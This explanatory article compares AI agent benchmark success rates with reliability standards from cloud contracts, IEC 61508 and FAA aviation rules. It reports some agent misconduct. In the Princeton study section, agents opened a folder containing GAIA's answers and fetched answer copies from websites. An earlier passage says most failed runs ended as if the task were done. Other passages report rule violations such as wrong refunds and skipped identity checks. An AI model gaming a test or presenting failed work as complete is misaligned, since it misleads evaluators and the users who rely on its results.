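# AI agent success rates compared with engineering reliability standards

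## Nines, success rates and the size of the gap

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. On realistic tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or fixing a software bug, agents often succeed between 50 and 95% of the time. Engineers set reliability targets of 99.9% to 99.9999999% for cloud services, industrial protection systems and aircraft. The gap matters when deciding whether to let an agent act alone, but the two sets of figures measure different things, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

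### Success, failure and nines

An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly on a single attempt, and its failure rate is one minus that. Both depend on what counts as correct. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built on simulated customer service, compares the database at the end of each conversation with the one correct final state. In one task, a simulated customer ends up returning a water bottle. The agent passes only if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's replies include the two sums of money the customer asked about. An agent can still pass while breaking a rule, for instance by issuing the return before the customer has confirmed it.

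An agent's success rate also measures the whole set-up, not just the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software around it that assembles its context, calls its tools and schedules checks. The same model may score differently in a different harness.

A nine is one factor of ten in the failure rate:

nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

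So 90% success is one nine, 99.9% is three, and rates in between come out as fractions.

| Success rate | One failure in | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 5 |
| 99.9999999% | 1,000,000,000 | 9 |

Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% adds forty percentage points but only 0.7 of a nine. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds a whole nine, even though the rate rises by less than one point. People who count in nines are usually thinking about effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and guessed that his five years there had covered two or three nines. This is an engineer's rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, percentages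 badly understate how much work remains.

### The gap at both ends

In the most favourable pairing, the agent succeeds on 95% of its tasks and the target is 99.9%. The agent fails on 5% of tasks and the target allows 0.1%, so it fails 50 times as often as the target allows, a shortfall of 1.7 nines. A 50% agent fails on half its tasks, while a target of nine nines allows one failure in a billion. That agent fails 500 million times as often as the target allows, a shortfall of 8.7 nines.

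A range from fifty to half a billion is too wide to guide any decision. A narrower one follows from *New Paper*, a post in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan introduce their research on agent reliability. They say autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time fails 100 to 10,000 times as often as that standard allows.

All of these ratios mix units, because an agent's failure rate is per task and the aviation target is per hour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives that target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent with a 95% success rate that handles ten short requests an hour will fail about once every two hours. If it instead does one long job per eight-hour day at the same success rate, it will fail about once every 160 hours, an hourly failure rate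 80 times lower.

Cloud targets raise a different problem because they usually concern availability, the share of time a service is up. Three nines of availability allow a little under nine hours of downtime a year, but even a service that never goes down can return wrong answers. Agent failures are also often harder to spot than outages. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents through simulated business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims, and examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts. In about 81% of them, the agent made at least one call meant to change a record and then ended normally, so the task would have looked complete to an observer.

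The two measures also treat severity differently. The aviation figure counts only catastrophes, whereas an agent benchmark typically counts a missing support ticket and a deleted database as one failure each. If one agent failure in a thousand did serious harm (an invented rate, for illustration), a 95% agent would do serious harm once in 20,000 tasks, or 4.3 nines on that narrower count. Much of the apparent gap can therefore depend on the share of failures that do serious harm, which a plain success rate leaves out.

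### Two agents that both score 80%

A single success rate also leaves out whether the failures fall on the same tasks each time. Researchers get at this by running an agent on one task several times and computing two quantities. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It came from code generation, where automatic tests can pick the working attempt out of the pile. pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer. If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

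pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score for a whole benchmark is the average of these over its tasks.

A predictable agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same 80% success rate as an erratic agent that solves every task with probability 0.8. Their scores differ over eight attempts per task. The predictable agent scores 80% on both pass^8, which requires every attempt to succeed, and pass@8, which requires at least one success. The erratic agent scores 0.8^8, or 17%, on pass^8 and 99.9997% on pass@8, because it almost never fails eight times in a row.

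Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against applying these formulas to a benchmark's overall average instead of to each task separately. Raising the shared 80% average to the eighth power gives 17% for both agents, which is 63 points too low for the predictable one. An average of 80% is compatible with any pass^8 from 17% to 80%.

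Real agents fall between the two extremes, at quite different points. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar average success rates, 58.3% and 57.4%, but GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on 231 tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 68. GPT-6 Astra also failed every attempt on 147 tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. The published pass^20 scores, 46.9% and 17.6%, come from a formula that slightly overestimates them; the raw counts give 45.6% and 13.4%. Even Kimi-K3 is far more consistent than a purely erratic agent with the same average, which would pass all 20 attempts on fewer than one task in 60,000.

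Rabanser and colleagues argue that a predictable agent is much easier to manage. Its owner can find the tasks it fails on, then fix the failures or stop giving it those tasks. An erratic agent may give one customer a refund and refuse another in identical circumstances.

Pass^k is easy to over-interpret because it measures repeated success on one task, whereas most deployed agents face a stream of different tasks. If eight requests are drawn at random from a large pool, the predictable agent and the erratic agent each have a 17% chance of handling all eight. In a thousand requests, each will fail about 200 times, so both have 0.7 nines of reliability. The advantage of predictability is that operators may be able to tell beforehand which requests to withhold from the agent.

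*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, conflates the two questions when it presents pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. It also gives an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials a pass^8 of 2.2%, rather than the 17% you get from 0.8^8. The difference comes from the way researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. This estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but for a single task with ten runs and k = 8 it can only be 0, 2.2, 20 or 100%, so you can learn very little from one such result.

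### Compounding over steps

Most agent tasks take many actions, so a low failure rate per action can still mean a high failure rate per task. Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the task is then p^n. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, and a 69-step task succeeds just under half the time.

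For a 100-step task to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.999% of the time. Small failure rates very nearly add up, so a 100-step task fails about 100 times as often as a single step. Measured in nines, the reliability required of each step in an n-step task is the reliability required of the whole task plus log₁₀(n), so each step needs one more nine every time the task gets ten times longer.

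The same calculation can make an agent look more reliable. If an agent completes 95% of its 100-step tasks, then on these assumptions it gets each step right about 99.95% of the time. Its reliability is 1.3 nines per task and 3.3 nines per step, and both figures are accurate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of this without discrete steps. If an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

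The data depart from that curve even at modest success rates. Ord's rule puts the 80% length at about a third of the 50% length, but Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found it was between a sixth and a quarter, and had too few tasks to measure the 95% length with confidence. Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that an agent's risk of failing probably declines as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). That paper argues that pooled data would show the same decline if the risk were constant within every task but higher in some tasks than others, because agents fail sooner on the harder tasks and the runs still going are mostly on easier ones.

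A more basic weakness of p^n is the premise that every step must go right. People make mistakes all the time and fix them, and agents sometimes do too. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) works out what a check after each step would do. Let the check catch a share c of real errors and repair a share r of those it catches. Let it also raise a false alarm on a share f of correct steps, and spoil a share b of the steps it wrongly flags. The success rate per step becomes

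p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Suppose, only for illustration, that c and r are 80%, f is 5% and b is 20%. The check then raises the success rate of a step with one nine of reliability from 95% to 97.25%, and that of a ten-step task from 60% to 76%. But it lowers the success rate of a step with two nines from 99% to 98.65%, because there are so few errors left to catch that the false alarms do more harm than the repairs can offset.

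Repair matters most on long tasks. Wang and colleagues give a toy model in which an error-free run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and an error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. With no repair, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure. With a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% of runs do.

Reports so far are discouraging about whether agents repair their errors that often. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes failure on long tasks to single early mistakes that agents rarely catch or reverse, rather than to more frequent mistakes. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because all 95 runs failed, these figures can't show how often agents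 recover from errors in runs that succeed.

There are also signs that p declines as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. In that case, a calculation based on an agent's early steps overestimates its success rate on the whole task.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims that because errors at different steps tend to occur together, long tasks fail exponentially more often than independence would predict, but this doesn't follow. If the error rate per step stays at 1%, concentrating the errors in fewer runs leaves more runs without any. In the extreme case, where all the errors fall in the same runs, a ten-step task succeeds 99% of the time, compared with about 90% if errors were independent. Clustering lowers the success rate when one error raises the overall rate of later ones or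 makes repair less likely. Wang and colleagues correctly treat p^n as a baseline that the actual success rate can exceed or fall below.

### What people make of the gap

Rabanser and colleagues think agents fall well short of the reliability that unattended, high-stakes work requires, and they don't expect agents built on language models to reach it on the present path. Others think the gap is closing quickly. They can point to Kwa and colleagues' finding that the length of software tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. Still others think aircraft and protection systems are the wrong standard for most of what agents do, either because a person checks the output before it takes effect or because, as Karpathy acknowledged in his interview with Patel, failure in many jobs may be less serious than in driving.

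## What engineering standards require and how it is shown

Aircraft and protection systems may be the wrong standard for agents, depending partly on what their reliability targets measure. Cloud providers, makers of industrial protection systems and aircraft manufacturers each measure reliability in different units and define failure differently.

### Uptime in cloud contracts

In a service level agreement, a cloud provider usually promises a minimum percentage of uptime each month and credits customers' bills if it falls short. Promises of 99.9% to 99.999% are common.

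| Uptime | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds |

These are commercial promises. A provider that misses one pays the credit and keeps operating, so the figure is the level the provider is willing to back with money, which may be higher or lower than what it usually achieves.

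Some agreements calculate downtime from the share of requests that return an error. An error here means that the server failed to answer properly, not that its answer was wrong, so this measure is less similar to an agent's success rate than it looks. If an agent gets 95% of its tasks right when its service is working, it succeeds on 94.9% of requests with three nines of uptime and 95.0% with five nines. Cloud targets are a reasonable standard for the infrastructure under an agent, but they have almost no bearing on whether the agent gets the answer right.

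### The four safety integrity levels

Industrial protection systems are a closer comparison, because their targets concern whether the system acts correctly when needed. The main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each protective function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

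The standard has two sets of limits because some protective functions rarely have to act. A function is in low-demand mode if it acts only when something goes wrong, and no more than once a year. In high-demand mode it has to act more often. In continuous mode it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation*, which reprints guidance from the IEC, gives furnace burner control and aircraft fly-by-wire controls as examples of functions that operate continuously. The limits below come from the tables in a late draft of the standard's first edition, IEC (1997). The 2010 edition kept them, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026).

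| SIL | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | The same as a success rate | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90 to 99% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99 to 99.9% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 to 99.99% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99 to 99.999% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

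Not every safety standard starts at three nines. In the first row, a SIL 1 function in low-demand mode may fail almost one time in ten. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would fall in the middle of the SIL 1 range, so it might seem that agents already meet an industrial safety standard.

They mostly don't, because the low-demand column relies on demands being rare. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, another of the IEC texts that Omron reprints, gives the formula for the average probability of failure on demand:

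PFDavg = h / d

Here d is how often the function has to act, and h is how often the owner can tolerate the accident it prevents. Suppose a tank reaches a dangerous pressure once every five years, and the owner will accept one explosion in a thousand years. Then h/d is 0.001 divided by 0.2, or 0.005. The function may fail once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2 and a success rate of 99.5%. If the pressure reached that point every day instead, and each failure to act caused an explosion, the same tolerance would allow only one failure in 365,000 demands, a success rate of about 99.9997%.

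An engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices points out that the per-demand and per-hour columns agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year. At that rate, a SIL 1 function that fails on one demand in ten would allow an accident about once in 100,000 hours, which is also the upper limit for SIL 1 in the per-hour column. Most agents handle requests continually, so they should be judged by the per-hour column. The more lenient per-demand range would suit an agent only if it protected against something that happened less than once a year.

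The standard also counts only dangerous failures towards the SIL limit. If the pressure system shuts the valve when nothing is wrong, the plant loses a day's production but nobody gets hurt, so the failure doesn't count. The equivalent for an agent would be to stop and hand the task to a person. A benchmark usually marks that as a failure if the task was possible, while a safety engineer might accept it. However, most of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined ended as if the task were done, so they were not safe stops.

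### The system that does the work and the system that guards it

Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to protective functions, which most agents are not. An agent that runs a process or handles refunds is more like a plant's ordinary control system, whose errors the protective functions are meant to catch.

The IEC draft has a rule for ordinary control systems that would apply well to agents. If a control system isn't built to the safety standard, its owner may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, however good its record. Any failure rate the owner does claim must be supported by operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database. The control system must also be separate from and independent of the systems that guard against its failures.

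This clause caps the credit that a control system can receive, but it doesn't set a minimum reliability. An owner can use a fairly unreliable controller as long as the protection around it is good enough. This supports the view that unattended agents are workable, since the agent itself then doesn't need many nines of reliability. But the protection has to meet stricter requirements if the controller fails often. If an agent ran a process around the clock and made a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 hours, its protection would have to act about four times a year, which would take it out of low-demand mode and put it under the stricter per-hour limits.

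The owner can multiply the guards' failure rates together only if the guards are also independent of each other. For the IEC, this means that they work on different principles, use different types of equipment, share no parts or services whose failure could disable all of them, share no operating, maintenance or test procedures, and are physically separate. If they don't meet all of these conditions, the owner needs an analysis showing that they are still independent enough. Two copies of one AI model, one acting and the other checking, would fail several of the conditions.

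The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, long before language-model agents existed. A draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions that cover artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The nine-nines figure comes from aviation. US regulations require manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to show that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it is. An advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show this. The circular measures likelihood as the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times the manufacturer expects the failure over the life of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours they will fly.

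| Severity | What happens | How likely it may be | Limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any frequency | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
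| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

Only the last row has nine nines. A broken entertainment screen has no reliability target, and the manufacturer doesn't have to calculate anything for minor failures.

The last row goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that severe accidents of this sort should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that every hazard on the aircraft added up to less than this was too much work, so the authority assumed that there were no more than 100 ways for the systems to cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share:

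1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives a slightly different account. It puts the accident rate in the 1970s at roughly four per million hours, 10% of which is four per 10 million. The authorities wanted new aircraft to do better, so they set the objective at one per 10 million and then divided by the same 100. The two accounts start from accident rates that differ by a factor of four but both arrive at one in a billion, which suggests that the figure was never very exact. The FAA doesn't treat it as exact either, and a manufacturer whose calculation comes out at three in a billion may still pass.

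The limit of one in a billion hours applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all displayed flight information while flying in cloud, not to the whole aircraft or to every error aboard. The limit for all catastrophes that systems cause is 100 times larger, at one in 10 million hours, or seven nines per hour. When Rabanser and colleagues compare agents with the aviation target, they use the limit for a single failure condition. For comparing a whole agent with a whole aircraft, seven nines is the better number, and it makes the gap two nines smaller.

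The FAA uses the values in its circular, including seven nines, to judge designs, and says they are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft that went through this process have been acceptably safe in service. That record is evidence that the whole process works, but it can't confirm each estimate of one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody finds out by testing whether a particular failure is that rare.

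### Every part is allowed to fail

Each part of an aircraft can be far less reliable than that, because the FAA's fail-safe principle requires the designer to assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during a flight, regardless of how unlikely that is, and to show that the result wouldn't be catastrophic. A narrow exception covers failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but the manufacturer can't use probabilities to argue for it.

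A catastrophe then normally takes at least two independent failures, and their probabilities multiply. The FAA gives the example of a backup that may have failed unnoticed. If the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of already being broken, the main component can be allowed to fail once in a million flight hours, for a combined probability of one in a billion per flight hour. If the main component fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the backup is broken has to be below 1 in 10,000 to stay under the same limit.

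A low enough combined probability of failure doesn't guarantee compliance, however. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a component has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a two-and-a-half-hour flight. Its backup has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being broken already, because maintenance crews check it only every 1,000 hours. The chance of both happening is one in a billion per flight, or less than half that per hour. The FAA still counts the design as non-compliant, because the chance that a hidden fault is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. The agency doesn't want aircraft to fly for long periods one failure away from disaster.

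The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), which proposed this rule, describes an accident that shows why it was needed. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve of a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The contamination and a short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died.

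Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, so two channels with a shared power supply count as one if a fault in the supply can disable both. It also expects manufacturers to look for shared mistakes in requirements, design, installation and maintenance, because a second copy of a system doesn't protect against a mistake that both copies contain, such as an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

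An agent's benchmark result and an aviation target therefore describe different levels of a system. The benchmark measures one agent, sometimes with a few checks built into its harness, while the target covers the failures that remain despite backups, alarms and crew procedures. Comparing the two directly is a bit like comparing the failure rate of one fuel pump with the crash rate of an airline.

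A defender of the comparison could reply that many agents act without safeguards. If an agent can delete a customer's database, and there is no backup or approval step, then the agent is the whole system and it is fair to hold it to a whole-system target. Such an agent violates the fail-safe principle however unlikely a mistake is, because a single mistake can cause the worst outcome. An aircraft designer could not satisfy that principle by making the part more reliable.

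### Software and pilots don't get a number

For hardware, manufacturers show compliance by calculation. They first list each system's functions and how each could fail, and rate the severity of each failure. For each serious failure, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would cause it. They then enter the components' failure rates, using service history where they have it, calculate the probability of that failure on an average flight, and divide by the flight's length in hours.

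This works because hardware failure rates are fairly stable. The FAA asks for a component's constant failure rate, measured after early defects have shown up and before the component wears out. But it warns that the data usually aren't precise enough for accurate estimates, so it wants manufacturers to be conservative.

Software doesn't wear out, so when it goes wrong, the cause is usually a mistake in the requirements, design or code that has been there from the start. The FAA calls such a mistake an error, which may cause a failure but isn't one itself. For a simple system, engineers can find errors by testing everything it can do. For a complex one, the FAA accepts that this may be impossible, because there are too many states to test or they can't all be listed.

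Manufacturers use development assurance instead. They write down what the system must do, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This process has to be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, from the US aviation standards body RTCA. It assigns each piece of software a level from A, if it could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, if it has no effect on safety. Level A requires the most checks, and someone other than the developer must do more of them. The level describes how carefully people developed the software and doesn't give a probability of failure.

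IEC 61508 makes the same division. The failure limits in its tables are targets, and according to the IEC draft, engineers can calculate only whether the hardware meets them. For design mistakes, including software bugs, they have to rely on qualitative methods and judgement.

Safety analyses don't assign probabilities to the mistakes of crews and maintenance workers either, because the FAA considers this infeasible at present. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response isn't too much work, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

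This seems to me the most awkward fact for anyone who wants to read the gap straight off the numbers.

An agent that picks the wrong customer account has made the kind of mistake a programmer or pilot makes, rather than suffered a component failure. Aviation has no target rate for such mistakes, and the one-in-a-billion calculation leaves them out. The agent's 95% success rate measures how often it avoids them.

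Development assurance is a demanding substitute for a numerical failure rate, and it's hard to see how a language model in its present form could pass it. The model's behaviour comes from training, so engineers have no written requirements that they can trace to the parts of the model that fulfil them. A low measured failure rate wouldn't be enough either. The FAA doesn't consider a calculated rate of one in a billion sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and there is plenty of such experience with agents.

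Limiting what the agent can do may be more promising. The FAA notes that a system can be very complex inside and still have malfunctions that are easy to predict. Its example is a system that warns of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Such a system can only fail by giving a false alert, giving misleading information or no longer predicting windshear. Unlike an agent with full control of a computer, an agent whose only tool issues refunds of up to $50 has a similarly short list of ways to do harm, even if the model behind it is hard to understand.

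### Putting an agent on the scales

With the units sorted out, we can redo the comparison for the earlier agent, which succeeds 95% of the time and handles ten short requests an hour. It fails about once every two hours. If we keep the invented assumption that one failure in a thousand does serious harm, the agent has one serious failure in 2,000 hours.

| Target | Limit per hour | All failures exceed it by | Serious failures exceed it by |
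|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, high demand or continuous | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 times | 50 times |
| Aviation, one major failure condition | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 times | 50 times |
| Aviation, all system-caused catastrophes together | 1 in 10 million | 5 million times | 5,000 times |
| Aviation, one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | 500 million times | 500,000 times |

The same agent misses its target by a factor of 50 or 500 million, depending on the row and which failures you count. The column for serious failures is the fairer comparison, since these targets all concern harm. The right row depends on how much harm the agent could do. If the worst outcome is comparable to a major failure on an aircraft, with perhaps some injuries, the shortfall is 1.7 nines. If the agent could kill many people, the shortfall is at least 3.7 nines.

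When a failure matters only during one phase of a flight, such as landing, the FAA has the manufacturer assess the risk for that phase instead of averaging it over a long cruise. By the same logic, an agent that sits idle for 23 hours and moves money for one should have its failure rate calculated over that one hour.

The table's weakest number is the assumption that one failure in 1,000 does serious harm, which has no data behind it. Every figure in the last column would be 100 times larger if the share were one in ten, and 100 times smaller if it were one in 100,000. An aircraft manufacturer has to sort possible failures by severity before it calculates anything. Most agent benchmarks don't do this, so they usually lack the information needed to choose a row or fill in the last column.

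The scales are also of little use for the harm that agents are most likely to do, because they measure injury, death and damage to safety margins. A wrongly denied insurance claim or a leaked customer list would have no safety effect on the aviation scale, and so no limit on how often it could happen. Hardly anyone would accept that for an insurer's agent. Neither the FAA nor the IEC has set a tolerable rate for such mistakes, so someone else has to, as the British authority did for Concorde.

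## Experiments that run agents on the same task several times

Anyone setting a tolerable error rate for an agent needs to know how often it makes mistakes and whether it makes them on the same tasks each time. Since 2024, researchers have run agents on the same tasks several times to find out.

### τ-bench and its successors

When Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in 2024, it had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4 playing the customer. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of its retail attempts and 35% of its airline attempts, or 48% averaged over the two. Its pass^8, the estimated chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25% in retail.

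An agent with the same 61% chance of success on every retail task would have passed all eight attempts only 2% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that because it was much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

Yao and colleagues also read 36 failed retail runs. In about 55% of them, the agent filled in a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it misunderstood the shop's rules, and in most of the rest it handled only part of a longer request. When they removed the rulebook, GPT-4o's success rate in retail fell by only four percentage points, so it had probably been relying on common sense. On airline tasks, where the baggage and refund rules are harder to guess, its success rate fell from 33% to 11%.

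Single-attempt scores have risen a lot since then. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, revises the retail and airline tasks and adds telecoms support. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists overall scores of 80% for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, from the Chinese company Meituan. LongCat got 99.3% on the telecoms tasks, slightly more than two nines, but only 76.5% on the airline tasks. Different models played the customer in different tests, so I wouldn't read much into the ranking, but the improvement since 2024 is too large for that to explain.

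Agents still succeed on every one of several attempts much less often than on a single attempt. Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on synthetic customer-service tasks and ran it four times on each τ²-bench task. In retail, it succeeded on 81.6% of single attempts but passed all four attempts on only 56.1% of tasks. An agent with the same 81.6% chance of success on every task would have passed all four attempts on about 44% of them.

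### What the Princeton study did

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University varied more than the number of attempts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

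Every agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Runs still differed because of factors such as rounding in the hardware and how busy the server was. Agents running at a higher temperature may well vary more than those in the study.

The team then had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, so that a question about the population of France's capital might begin "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" In other runs, the team injected faults, such as a failed login or a broken tool, with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the data that tools returned. After finishing, each agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity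 check.

To measure agreement between the five runs, the study uses outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04.

Suppose an agent attempts each task five times. It succeeds on all five runs for 50% of the tasks, on none for 20%, and on four for 30%. Its success rate is 74%, and its outcome consistency is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.81. Two runs picked at random from the five on a task would have different outcomes 12% of the time.

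### How the 15 agents did

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores across both sets of tasks. Every score except the success rate runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What a score of 1 would mean | Range over 15 agents | Agent with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | – | 17 to 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | All five runs agree on every task | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.85 |
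| Fault robustness | Injected faults cost no successes | 0.81 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Rewording costs no successes | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | Every success got a higher confidence rating than every failure | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Compliance | No task involved a broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 | 0.99 |

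Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. When an agent attempted the same task twice, one attempt succeeded and the other failed between 8% and 28% of the time. For the agent with the 80% success rate, this happened about 9% of the time, compared with the 32% expected if it had an 80% chance of success on every task. The best agents are therefore much closer to full consistency than to that 32%, but a 9% chance of a different result from the same request is still far too high for a bank or an insurer.

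These figures come from the final version of the study. The preprint reported lower consistency, between 30 and 75%, but its formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result, so it was in effect reporting the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The team also found that the harness had left GAIA's answers in a folder that agents could open, and that in many runs agents had gone straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The final version blocks both routes.

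Agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some succeeded up to a quarter less often when the task was reworded. A likely reason is that a fault produces an error message, while a misread instruction doesn't. The losses were mostly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, so some of the loss may also come from versions that accidentally changed the task.

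The confidence ratings matter most to anyone who wants to deploy an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and have people handle the other 10%. That plan depends on discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5, and the agent with the highest success rate scored 0.54. On the τ-bench tasks, for most models, handing over the runs with the lowest confidence would have worked no better than handing over runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

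Calibration has improved a lot in recent models, but that doesn't help identify which tasks an agent failed. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings are the same for successes and failures.

Rule-breaking has become rarer too. Depending on the agent, violations occurred on about 1% to 33% of tasks. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. GPT-4o graded most violations as low or moderate in severity.

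### Small gains over 24 months

The study's best-known claim is that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while success rates have climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The four 2026 models that the team added all had clearly higher success rates than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

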